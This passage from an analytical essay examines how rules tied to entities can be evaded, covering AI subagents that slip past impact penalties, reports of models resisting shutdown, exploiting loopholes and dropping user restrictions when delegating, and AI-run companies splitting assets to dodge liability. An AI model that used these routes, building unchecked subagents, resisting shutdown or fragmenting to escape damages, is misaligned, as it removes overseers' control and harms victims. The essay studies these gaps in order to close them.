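*Copperweld* supports only the first row. The parent and the co-op may have a single interest as companies, but the parent doesn't share a baker's interest in not getting burned. Asking *American Needle*'s question about the people inside the firm gives a better answer, since the bakers still have their own interests. Similarly, under the hospital rules, patients keep their protection even when the building has lost its own. Just as one statistical boundary can sit inside another, a baker is still an entity after she joins a firm, and the firm can consent only to what it has the right to allow.

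The objection is that organisations couldn't function if everyone inside had a veto. People join them partly so that a majority or a manager can make decisions, and the bakers did agree to majority votes about the grain. But those were votes among forty people who would share any loss. If the co-op gave away 100 sacks, each baker would lose 2.5, including those who voted for it. The new parent loses nothing by moving the grain to another of its own stores, so the AI shouldn't assume that the bakers' agreement extends to the parent's decisions.

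The sale may settle the question of the grain. If the distributor paid a fair price and the nineteen bakers who voted against the merger received their share, those bakers have been compensated, although they never agreed to sell. But buying the co-op doesn't give the distributor the right to endanger the people who work there.

The *Copperweld* majority accepted that buying up companies can itself break the law if the purpose is to restrain trade, and that the resulting common ownership is then no defence. Similarly, if the bakers have refused a request and the distributor buys the co-op to get around them, the AI should treat the refusal as still in force. A simple rule would apply the old consent requirement to every request made before the merger. Nobody would then have to prove the buyer's purpose, but the distributor could avoid the rule by buying the co-op before making the request.

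Asking each baker directly works only if they can refuse without serious consequences. A baker who turns down the new owner may lose her job, unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery and go home. A secret ballot would hide who had refused, but that wouldn't help if the owner was willing to dismiss all forty.

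## AI systems that create other agents outside the rule's reach

The distributor's AI can get around its consent rule without changing the bakers' co-op, by writing a purchasing program that empties the co-op's store. A rule addressed to agent A doesn't cover agent B, even if A built B. Forbidding the AI to cause anyone else to take grain would cover the program, but it might also cover selling a lorry to someone who later uses it to steal grain.

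AI safety researchers have studied this problem most closely for impact penalties, which lower an AI's score when it changes the world, or its own power over the world, too much. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong worked through a small example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

### Two buttons and a second robot

A robot called A moves around a grid one square at a time. It earns a reward the first time any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward shrinks with each turn before then. The grid also has a red button, which stands for some power that the designers don't want A to gain, so they penalise A for becoming better able to get the red button pressed.

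If A needs d turns to reach the red button, its ability is γᵈ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A starts eight turns away, so the penalty is

penalty = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

With γ = 0.9, A's ability is about 0.43 at the start and 0.9 next to the red button, where the penalty is 0.47. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, and a long corridor stays at least eight squares away from it. If the penalty has enough weight, A takes the long corridor, as its designers intended.

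But A can also assemble a second robot, B, and send it down the short corridor. When B is beside the red button, B could press it in one move, but the formula measures only how soon A could get it pressed, and A is still eight turns away. B goes on to the blue button, and A collects the reward without a penalty.

This works only if A can't steer B. If B would obey a shout of "go south!", A could get the red button pressed in one turn, and A's measured ability would rise. A therefore gains by giving up control of B, much as a company on the US export list can gain by selling 51% of a subsidiary. B's route must also avoid the red button. Otherwise A could get the button pressed just by waiting, and A's measured ability would rise as B got closer. The designers wanted A not to have the ability to press the button, but the result is only that neither robot presses it.

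In his companion post, *In theory*, Armstrong argues that A can build B without a penalty by designing B to help or hinder A just enough to keep A's measured ability unchanged. He assumes that A can build B in a single action and that B can see what A is trying to do. He concedes that the part of his case most open to criticism is the claim that A can build a subagent step by step without a penalty.

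A can also reduce the penalty without a second robot, because the penalty depends on what A could do later and A can restrict its own future choices. For example, if A first made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it.

### How three penalties fare

Armstrong compares three penalties. *Twenty billion questions* penalises changes to a very large number of facts about the world. *Relative reachability* penalises an agent for losing the ability to bring about various states of the world. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve various goals, mainly to stop it from gaining power.

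Each needs a baseline. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if A had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise baseline* is the world as it would be if A had done nothing only on its latest turn.

| Penalty | With the inaction baseline | With the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | A subagent makes no difference | A subagent defeats it |
| Relative reachability | Still stops A from losing abilities | A subagent defeats it |
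| Attainable utility preservation | Mostly fails to limit A's power | A subagent defeats it |

The stepwise baseline fails because A can build B and then do nothing. The baseline also assumes that A does nothing, so the penalty is zero on every later turn, whatever B does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in the series, concludes that this undermines every impact measure.

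Relative reachability does better with the inaction baseline because A has to stay capable. In one version of the grid, A must give up its own legs to make B mobile. If B is then independent, A can no longer get the red button pressed and is penalised for the loss, which it can avoid by keeping B under its orders. A therefore benefits from building an independent agent when the rule limits gaining power, and an obedient one when the rule limits losing it. Penalising both is harder to get around, but Armstrong thinks a clever agent could still manage it, and compares this to someone who carries very little cash but always has a bank card.

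### Can the penalty cover the subagent too?

An obvious remedy is to add B's abilities to A's, but the designers would have to define a subagent in advance. Armstrong points out that B could be a boulder that A sets rolling, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Momentum fixes the boulder's path, but that doesn't distinguish it from a robot, whose path is fixed by its program. In a later exchange, *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he called identifying subagents a "very tricky unsolved problem" that he felt was unsolvable.

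The other person in that exchange replied that nobody needs to identify subagents. The designers could compare the world with one in which A never built B, and penalise any departure from the state just before the building began. They only have to recognise that one state. The other person agreed with a second problem Armstrong had raised, that a penalty for building B isn't enough if every other useful action carries a larger one. Designers want A to do something, so they will set the penalty low enough to permit some useful actions. B can control its effects very finely, so building it might be the useful action with the smallest penalty.

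The reply leaves that second problem open, but it does show that a rule can cover B without a definition of "subagent".

For the distributor's AI, such a rule might be that the co-op must not lose, without its consent, any grain it would have kept if the AI had done nothing. The rule applies whether the AI causes the loss through a subagent, a program or a boulder. It also makes the AI responsible for some remote consequences. If the AI sells flour to a baker who uses the profits to hire burglars to rob the co-op, the co-op loses grain it would otherwise have kept, but few people would say that the AI had crossed the co-op's boundary.

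A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the same difficulty with a story about Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on Carl's age and many other details, which the commenter expected robust measures would have to include. Another commenter called responsibility a red herring and said that simple measures already work in complex environments. That may be true of limits on an agent's power, but a boundary rule depends on consent and on who did what, so it can hardly avoid considering responsibility.

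### Will an agent that accepts shutdown build others that do?

A rule that an AI must let people switch it off has the same gap. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Nate Soares and colleagues addressed this gap in their 2015 definition of a *corrigible* agent, one that people can correct. They required the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system "as the system evolves". Later definitions are often narrower. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could meet all three conditions and still build a second agent that has no shutdown button.

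Thornley proposes training agents to be neutral about when they are shut down, so that they would never give anything up to delay it. He concedes that it is hard to ensure that such agents always prefer to build others that people can shut down. But he points out that an AI can copy itself perfectly by copying its parameters, and the copies will be neutral too. To build an agent that resists shutdown, it would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Developers could also watch for AIs building such agents more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. And a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to keep its subagents secret, so people would probably notice them.

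The argument from copying is sound but limited, because an agent that needs help doesn't have to copy itself or train another model. It can give the work to a different model that a company already offers, and developers often combine models this way to save money. A shutdown button that stopped everything an agent had started would help, provided someone kept a record of what the agent started.

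Evidence on whether current models accept shutdown is mixed even without subagents. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that the experiment used one harmless task, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The experiment doesn't test Thornley's argument, because none of the models had to build another agent.

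### Do language models exploit the wording of rules?

Models can choose a convenient reading of an ambiguous instruction. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models that were told to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%), whether it had ten objects or 10,000 and regardless of their value. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the wording, while the Qwen models and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave more than one.

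Choi and colleagues also tested rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be grouped in two ways. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs reversed, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing overall. In a card game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched readings to its own advantage more often than the other commercial models did, but far from always. A version about tax law is harder to interpret because many models treated lower tax payments as what the government would want.

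These models are now old, and the researchers had given them the conflicting goal, but businesses also give AI systems conflicting goals. The distributor's AI has instructions to keep costs down and to get "the organisation's" consent, and it may find a reading of "organisation" that makes consent less expensive to get.

Models can also search real rules, which are longer. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked models for ways to minimise US tax, and one model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. Because the models were asked to do this, the result shows ability more than inclination.

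Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to testing the restructuring of entities. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model wrote plans, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

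On average, the trained model found the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments, and 91% of its strategies matched one. The untrained model found 54% when the same number of plans were sampled from it. The real cases include the Texas two-step, and in the bankruptcy environment the trained model found 90% of the loopholes. Multiplying the penalties by twenty delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

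Some of this may be memory, since the model's training data probably described famous loopholes. Liu and colleagues therefore included 20 invented rule systems and rewrote each one for a fictional world. In the fictional versions, a model trained on the rules found 52% of the planted loopholes, while sampling from the untrained model found 61%. But a model trained on the real regulations did better on both invented sets than models trained on those sets, with the largest gap exceeding 15 percentage points.

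The scoring may also give too much credit to broad strategies, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. One plan for buying cheap air tickets, which reads like a list of travel tips, matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. Another language model did the matching, and it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

One of the ten types of loophole that the researchers used for the invented systems concerns eligibility. Examples include registering shell companies to multiply a tax incentive and opening several accounts to get around a quota. The researchers don't report a separate success rate for this type. None of these experiments gave a model a boundary-based constraint and let it split, merge or create the entities that the constraint protected. A direct test would give an agent a consent rule and the ability to register and merge companies, then check whether it registered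 or merged them more often when doing so removed the need for consent.

### Rules that get lost in delegation

An AI can also stop following a rule without intending to exploit it. In July 2026, a user asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, cite this case and measure how often agents exceed their instructions when they delegate. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments but issue none until the user approved.

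Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 11.7% when supervisors divided the work among subagents, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Groups of agents without a supervisor stayed at 0.7%, so adding agents wasn't enough to produce the higher rates. In more than 70% of the cases where the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff between agents. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more access to tools, so the number of levels may not explain the whole increase.

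Their results also bear on Thornley's argument from copying. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised copies of itself, the team took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. When it supervised a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%, compared with roughly 9% for teams made up entirely of the cheaper model. Sol often left out the restriction when it passed on a task, but copies of Sol rarely took reserved actions even then.

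Even a perfect copy may behave differently when it takes orders from another agent. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then in pairs in which one copy could delegate to another:

| Model | Fully complied alone | Passed on a harmful instruction | Subordinate fully carried out its instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |
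| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

Ying and colleagues compare the first and last columns of figures and conclude that delegation makes most models more dangerous. But a subordinate counts as fully carrying out its instruction even if the delegating copy had removed the harmful part, which may explain much of the increase for GPT-5 and Gemini. The delegating copies were also under pressure to finish, such as a deadline, while the models working alone apparently weren't. The increase for DeepSeek is harder to dismiss, because it passed on harmful instructions about twice as often as it complied alone. Claude became safer in a pair, so delegation doesn't always weaken a restriction.

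*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes that subagents inherit their restrictions in a signed record, which the system checks before any critical action. Xu and colleagues tested a related idea, in which each agent passed on a list of permissions that it could narrow but not widen. This stopped the reserved actions, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that task completion fell by up to 36 percentage points. Checking every action against the user's original request worked better, reducing reserved actions for every set of models and lowering completion by only 1.6 points overall.

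Under this approach, the distributor would check every purchase against the original consent rule, whichever agent made it. Nobody would need to decide whether the purchasing program was a subagent, a tool or something else. The check would still miss any agent that bought grain by another route, so the distributor would also have to control who could spend its money. A single agent can also be the wrong unit to check, because checking agents one at a time can miss what they do together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 finding by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had acted together.

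## Companies run by AI systems that can copy themselves

Before a court can punish an AI system for breaking a rule, the court has to decide how many AI systems it is dealing with. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes putting AI systems in charge of companies so that courts can count the companies instead. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute think such companies would help AI systems escape punishment. The disagreement is somewhat urgent because Delaware and Argentina have both drafted laws for companies that AI agents manage.

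### Finding the human and finding the AI

*How to Count AIs* opens with a scenario set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to inspect nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because at least one of the agents had used default login details to connect the house to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

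*Thin identity* means knowing which human is behind an act, so that a court can hold that person liable for ordering it or carelessly allowing it. Banks do something similar when they check their customers' identities. But everyone who runs an agent has some reason to make it hard to trace, and starting another copy of a model is, by the paper's estimate, millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

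A registry could help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person. Its definition of an agent includes any copy an agent makes of itself, so copying wouldn't take an AI outside the scheme. But a company is usually a legal person, so the registry might lead an investigator to an empty company.

*Thick identity* means knowing which AI systems pursue the same goals and so form one agent. *How to Count AIs* argues that courts also need this, because the humans behind an AI often can't predict or monitor what it does. If a Walmart employee kills someone, the law can punish the employee as well as Walmart, since the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. Likewise, a court could deter an AI by taking away resources it needs for its goals. The AI doesn't have to be conscious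 for this to work, as long as it responds to penalties.

The right unit to treat as one agent could be anything from a single conversation to a swarm of different models, and the same problem arises in counting digital minds. Developers already have to guess. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of its models, partly to give them less reason to resist shutdown. If the agent with the goals is a single conversation, preserving the parameters does not preserve that agent.

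### Anna and Betty

The paper uses a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain what a correct count would achieve. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame.

Suppose first that Betty cares only about herself. Then punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents and punish whichever one broke the rule.

Now suppose that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. Punishing only one of them, even the guilty one, achieves little, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

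An aggregation rule wouldn't catch the second pair, because neither twin owns or controls the other and nobody else controls them both. Only their goals connect them, and goals are much harder to observe than a shareholding. If the court misjudges those goals, it punishes an innocent person for her sister's crime. Courts occasionally accept that risk. In a Brazilian case cited in the paper, a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins had fathered a child and neither would admit it, so the court made both pay child support.

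It isn't clear which pair AI copies resemble. In shutdown experiments by Palisade Research, some models resisted more when also told that the computer was hosting "the only copy of you" and that they would never run again. *How to Count AIs* treats this as a sign that some models care about their copies. That may be right, but the added wording also makes the situation sound more like a story about a machine fighting for its life, and that alone might make a model resist more.

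### The A-corp

The paper's solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which works as follows:

1. People form the A-corp, and a public record names them as its owners. A sale of the company takes effect only once that record shows the new owner.
2. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits in its own name.
3. It has a secure digital certificate. The owner gives this to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other AIs.
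4. When an AI presents the certificate, the law treats its act as the A-corp's. A contract or transfer without the certificate has no legal effect.
5. If the A-corp does harm, it pays damages from its own assets. Its owners may also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The certificate and the public record together provide thin identity, at least for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal with an AI that has no certificate. They are less useful against an AI that breaks into a network or empties a grain store, because it doesn't need to show the victim a certificate.

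For this reason the law would have to push AI systems into A-corps. The paper accepts that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and suggests requiring it for access to things AIs need, such as American markets or computing power. Restricting computing power would work only if AIs had no other source of it, and Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without a data centre.

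Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to inspect the AIs' goals. Whatever an AI wants, it needs money, energy and above all computing power, which it would hold through an A-corp. If a manager gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the company's money on its own projects or commit crimes that the company gets blamed for. Managers therefore have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to keep auditing them. Some managers will choose badly, but their companies will run out of money and close. Each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with one set of goals, which a fine should deter.

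This account seems plausible within a single company. Human managers don't give the company's bank details to strangers either, and an AI manager that did would soon lose its computing power.

### Many companies, with one at risk

But the resource argument only gives AIs a reason to keep strangers out of their company. It doesn't give a group with a shared goal a reason to keep everything in one company, and the group may do better with a hundred companies. *How to Count AIs* says that its proposal can govern AIs that care about their copies "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". If each copy runs its own A-corp, the A-corps are in the position of the second pair of twins.

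Suppose a group of AIs with one shared goal controls assets worth 1,000 sacks of grain. It can gain 60 sacks by taking something from the bakers' co-op, at a cost to the bakers of 200. There is a 50% chance that a court will trace the act to the company that did it and order full compensation. That company can't pay more than it owns, so if the group divides its assets equally among n companies, its expected loss is

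0.5 × min(200, 1,000/n)

The table assumes that the guilty company passes its gain to a sister company before the court acts.

| Companies | Assets of each | Expected loss | Expected net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | −40 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | −40 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | +10 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | +55 |

With one company, the threat of damages makes the AIs leave the co-op alone. With nine or more, they gain by breaking the rule. With a hundred, the bakers recover only 10 of their 200 sacks even when they win, and the group can try again with the next company. Doubling the damages wouldn't help, because the guilty company already loses everything it has.

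Competition doesn't solve this problem either. It is supposed to eliminate companies that waste their resources, but a group that sacrifices one company in a hundred loses only 1% of its assets. If anything, competition would favour groups that are good at confining their losses.

A lawmaker could require each company to hold a minimum amount of capital. Deterring the crime in this example would take 120 sacks, because a 50% chance of losing 120 cancels a gain of 60. That requirement would shut out an honest company that needs only 20 sacks to do business, and it would still be too low to deter crimes that bring in more. A lawmaker could also make companies that share a goal pay for each other's damage, as with the second pair of twins. But a court would then have to find out which companies share a goal, and the A-corp was meant to make that unnecessary.

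The public record of owners is a better clue. If one person owns all hundred companies, a court can see that, and the law could make the companies liable for one another. But a software firm might sell purchasing agents to a thousand shops, each of which owns an A-corp run by a copy of the same model. The record would then show a thousand unrelated owners. There are a thousand separate agents if each copy cares only about its own shop's supplies, but there may be only one if the copies share a goal that any of them can advance.

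The shops have money at stake, which gives them a reason to watch their agents and switch suppliers after a scandal. That is probably the best protection in this case, but it comes from the human owners looking after their investment, so it is closer to thin identity than to thick identity.

### Sister companies that go to court

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any rights for AI systems would lead towards the loss of human control. Part of their argument concerns companies run by AI, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic (2026) describes their main scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations that run on blockchain software, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the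 group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and founds new companies to hold them. This resembles a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many false identities, except that each identity here also has the right to sue.

An earlier version of the idea appears in *Human Indignity* (2018), which warned that an AI-run company could set up a "suicidal corporation" to do something illegal on its behalf and then cease to exist. This keeps the blame away from the parent company. Hoel and Aguirre's sister companies also wear regulators down, because each new company may need a new case.

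No group of AI-run companies has done this yet, but the German sausage companies and the American trucking companies did smaller versions of it with people in charge, so the legal moves are possible. Software would make them cheaper and remove the fear of prison. A human manager considering breaking the law has to weigh the expected profit against the expected fine and possible jail time, whereas Markovic notes that an M-corp faces a fine or dissolution at worst. Anyone who told the M-corp to break the law could still go to prison, so the difference matters most when no person told it to.

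*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is less concerned about companies, arguing that an AI-run company already has an off-switch because states can dissolve the corporations they create. This is true of each company taken separately, since a dissolved company can no longer own property or sign contracts. But the software that ran it can still run a sister company, and a state can't dissolve a company registered in another country, though it may be able to stop that company from doing business locally.

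Victims could also sue the people who built or used the AI. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own, but the victim still has to find that person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) predicts that treating an AI as a legal person would bring this defence back. The maker of a self-driving car could say that the car itself should pay, which would be an "empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

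### An accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would also give each AI agent something like a licence plate that links it to a human supervisor, and ban AI reasoning that people can't read. For companies registered abroad, they suggest using international anti-money-laundering rules to cut M-corps off from banks.

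The person legally responsible for a company may not really control it. The forum post *machine organizations* describes a hypothetical future OpenAI in which machines do most of the work and a human is the responsible officer only on paper. Imprisoning that person wouldn't change what the company does, and it wouldn't deter the AIs unless they cared what happened to the officer or needed the officer for something.

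According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

The second gap looks serious, given that American farms added supposed managers to gain extra payments. A stand-in for an AI company would take a bigger risk than those managers and charge more for it, but many companies could split the fee. If someone wants $500,000 a year to risk prison, a thousand companies could each pay $500. The threat of prison also weakens as the number of companies grows, because a person who already faces a long sentence has little more to lose when the next company breaks the law.

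A limit on how many companies one person may answer for would make stand-ins more expensive. It would also fit the demand for real control, since nobody can properly supervise a thousand businesses. Regulators could check for control by asking whether the person has ever overruled the AI, can explain the company's main decisions and can shut the company down. A paid stand-in could learn to pass this check, but one who can shut the company down would still be useful in an emergency.

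### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, began work on AI-managed companies with the Delaware General Assembly's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The resolution directed the state's AI commission to design a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which businesses can get exemptions from some rules. By the end of 2025, a group formed by Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez was working on a structure, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

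The resulting draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose manager is an AI agent. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the General Assembly. Markovic wrote in December that it had cleared a legislative subcommittee.

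In the Fortune commentary *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form makes an AI's conduct traceable and gives victims "a defined target" for damages. Both have an interest in the idea, since Nay runs the company Norm Ai and Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run the proposed test. How useful that target is to victims depends on the rules about the entities' owners, capital and number.

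**Owners.** Each AIC has exactly one owner, which can't be another AIC. This prevents a direct chain of AI-run companies, though the text doesn't seem to stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owns the next AIC. During the trial, the owner has to be a Delaware company or similar entity, not an individual. The AIC's founding certificate names that entity but not who owns it. *How to Count AIs* points out that the certificate of an ordinary Delaware LLC doesn't have to name its owners either. A victim searching public records might therefore trace the AIC to an LLC but not find out who owns the LLC.

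Regulators would know more, because the application has to name a contact person and disclose the criminal convictions of key staff. But the draft exempts these records from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, so journalists and rival businesses couldn't use them to notice that the same people were behind fifty AICs. The owner also appoints a human representative, but the draft doesn't require this person to control the AIC and doesn't make them personally responsible for what it does, so the draft doesn't meet Hoel and Aguirre's condition.

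**Capital.** The Secretary of State sets a minimum amount. An AIC must hold at least that much in cash, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than the minimum. If it falls short, the owner has to put in more money, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this.

Read literally, that rule leaves very little to gain from splitting a business into a hundred AICs. Suppose the minimum is 50 sacks, and an AIC with 80 sacks does 200 sacks' worth of damage to the co-op. The AIC now needs more than 250 sacks, so its owner must add more than 170. If the owner has ninety-nine other AICs, creditors can also reach its stake in them. However, the draft also says that an owner isn't liable for an AIC's debts merely because it is the owner. A court would have to decide how to reconcile these provisions.

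The group could avoid the problem by giving each AIC a different owner with hardly any assets. An applicant must prove at the start that it has enough capital, but the draft sets no minimum for it afterwards. An AIC also may not pay its owner if that would leave the AIC short of capital, but the rule doesn't mention payments to a sister company. The co-op would have to rely on the owner's duty to top up the AIC, on general law against cheating creditors, or on successor liability where it applies.

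The draft doesn't limit how many AICs one owner can have. Each new use of AI needs its own application, which a committee normally decides within 30 days and can refuse. Each AIC also pays a tax of $1,000 a year. The tax wouldn't discourage anyone with much to gain, but the committee could, because a group that needs approval for every company can't quickly replace the ones it loses. After the trial, a permanent law could remove this protection by letting anyone form an AIC by filing a certificate.

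The draft has stronger answers to some of Hoel and Aguirre's other worries. They expect M-corps to tie regulators up in court, but Delaware's Secretary of State could order an AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion of a violation. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a judge. This process would be fast but hard on wrongly suspected owners. Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle to prove what an AI intended, because the evidence could run to millions of documents. Under the draft, the law would presume that an AI intended whatever it did and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen.

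Applicants must swear that they can terminate the AI agent as well as the company. This requirement deals with software that outlives its company, if the owner controls every copy.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, objects to the whole plan. Companies have gained many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on elections, and he argues that an AI running a company would in effect inherit them. Rules about capital don't address that objection, since a solvent AIC could still spend money on politics if its stated purpose allowed it.

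### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of "non-human corporations" in June 2026. He first described them, in a speech quoted by the blogger Nick Stevens, as companies run entirely by AI agents, in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that countries that make AIs legal persons risk becoming "an AI state", in which non-human corporations in effect rule the people. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) partly agreed, but added that ordinary corporations already pursue profit regardless of the harm to human life.

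The bill was more cautious than the speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported in early July that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Creditors can pursue the promoter's own wealth once the company's money has gone, so the promoter serves the same purpose as the minimum capital and the owner's duty to top it up in Delaware.

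Unlimited liability also makes splitting less attractive. If one promoter backs a hundred companies, the creditors of every company can pursue that person, so splitting the assets further doesn't protect the promoter's wealth. To keep creditors from all pursuing the same person, the group would need a hundred promoters, preferably people who own nothing. Argentina could require each promoter to show enough wealth or insurance to cover the harm that all of their companies might do, and raise the amount with each company they add.

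## Which tests of what counts as one entity resist manipulation

If Argentina made a promoter prove more wealth for each added company, it would raise the price of creating one. A test of what counts as one entity resists manipulation when creating an extra entity that passes it costs more than the extra entity is worth. Suppose a second veto is worth 100 sacks of grain to the bakers' co-op. If the distributor's AI gives a veto to every registered company, and registration costs one sack, the bakers would gain 99 sacks by registering a second company. If the AI also requires separate staff and capital, which would cost the bakers 150 sacks, splitting doesn't pay unless they wanted a separate company anyway.

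### When faking pays

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between Jury, who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule and can change whatever it measures, at a cost. For instance, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school counted books when choosing pupils, parents could buy cheap ones that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

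Keeping the rule secret doesn't help for long, because people can work it out from the decisions. The bakers could register several kinds of company and see which ones the AI consults.

Jury can instead set a higher threshold. Suppose the AI wants to give a veto to companies with at least four independent employees, the veto is worth 100 sacks to a company, and keeping a fake employee on the books costs 24. A company will pay for up to four fakes, so if the AI requires only four employees, a company with no real staff can pass. If the AI requires eight, a company with four real employees can still pass by adding four fakes for 96 sacks. A company with three won't try, because it would need five fakes, which cost 120 sacks, more than the veto is worth.

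*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for rules that add up weighted features, if the costs of changing those features also add up. If Jury raises the bar by the largest increase in score that anyone would pay for, the people who pass are exactly those who would have passed the original bar honestly. But a company with four real employees now has to spend 96 sacks on fakes to get a veto it already deserved.

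In the model, everyone who fakes spends their whole budget on the feature that adds the most points per unit spent. If a test awards points for staff, premises and letterheads, the difficulty of faking a pass therefore depends only on whichever feature has the cheapest points, unless the test limits how many points each feature can earn.

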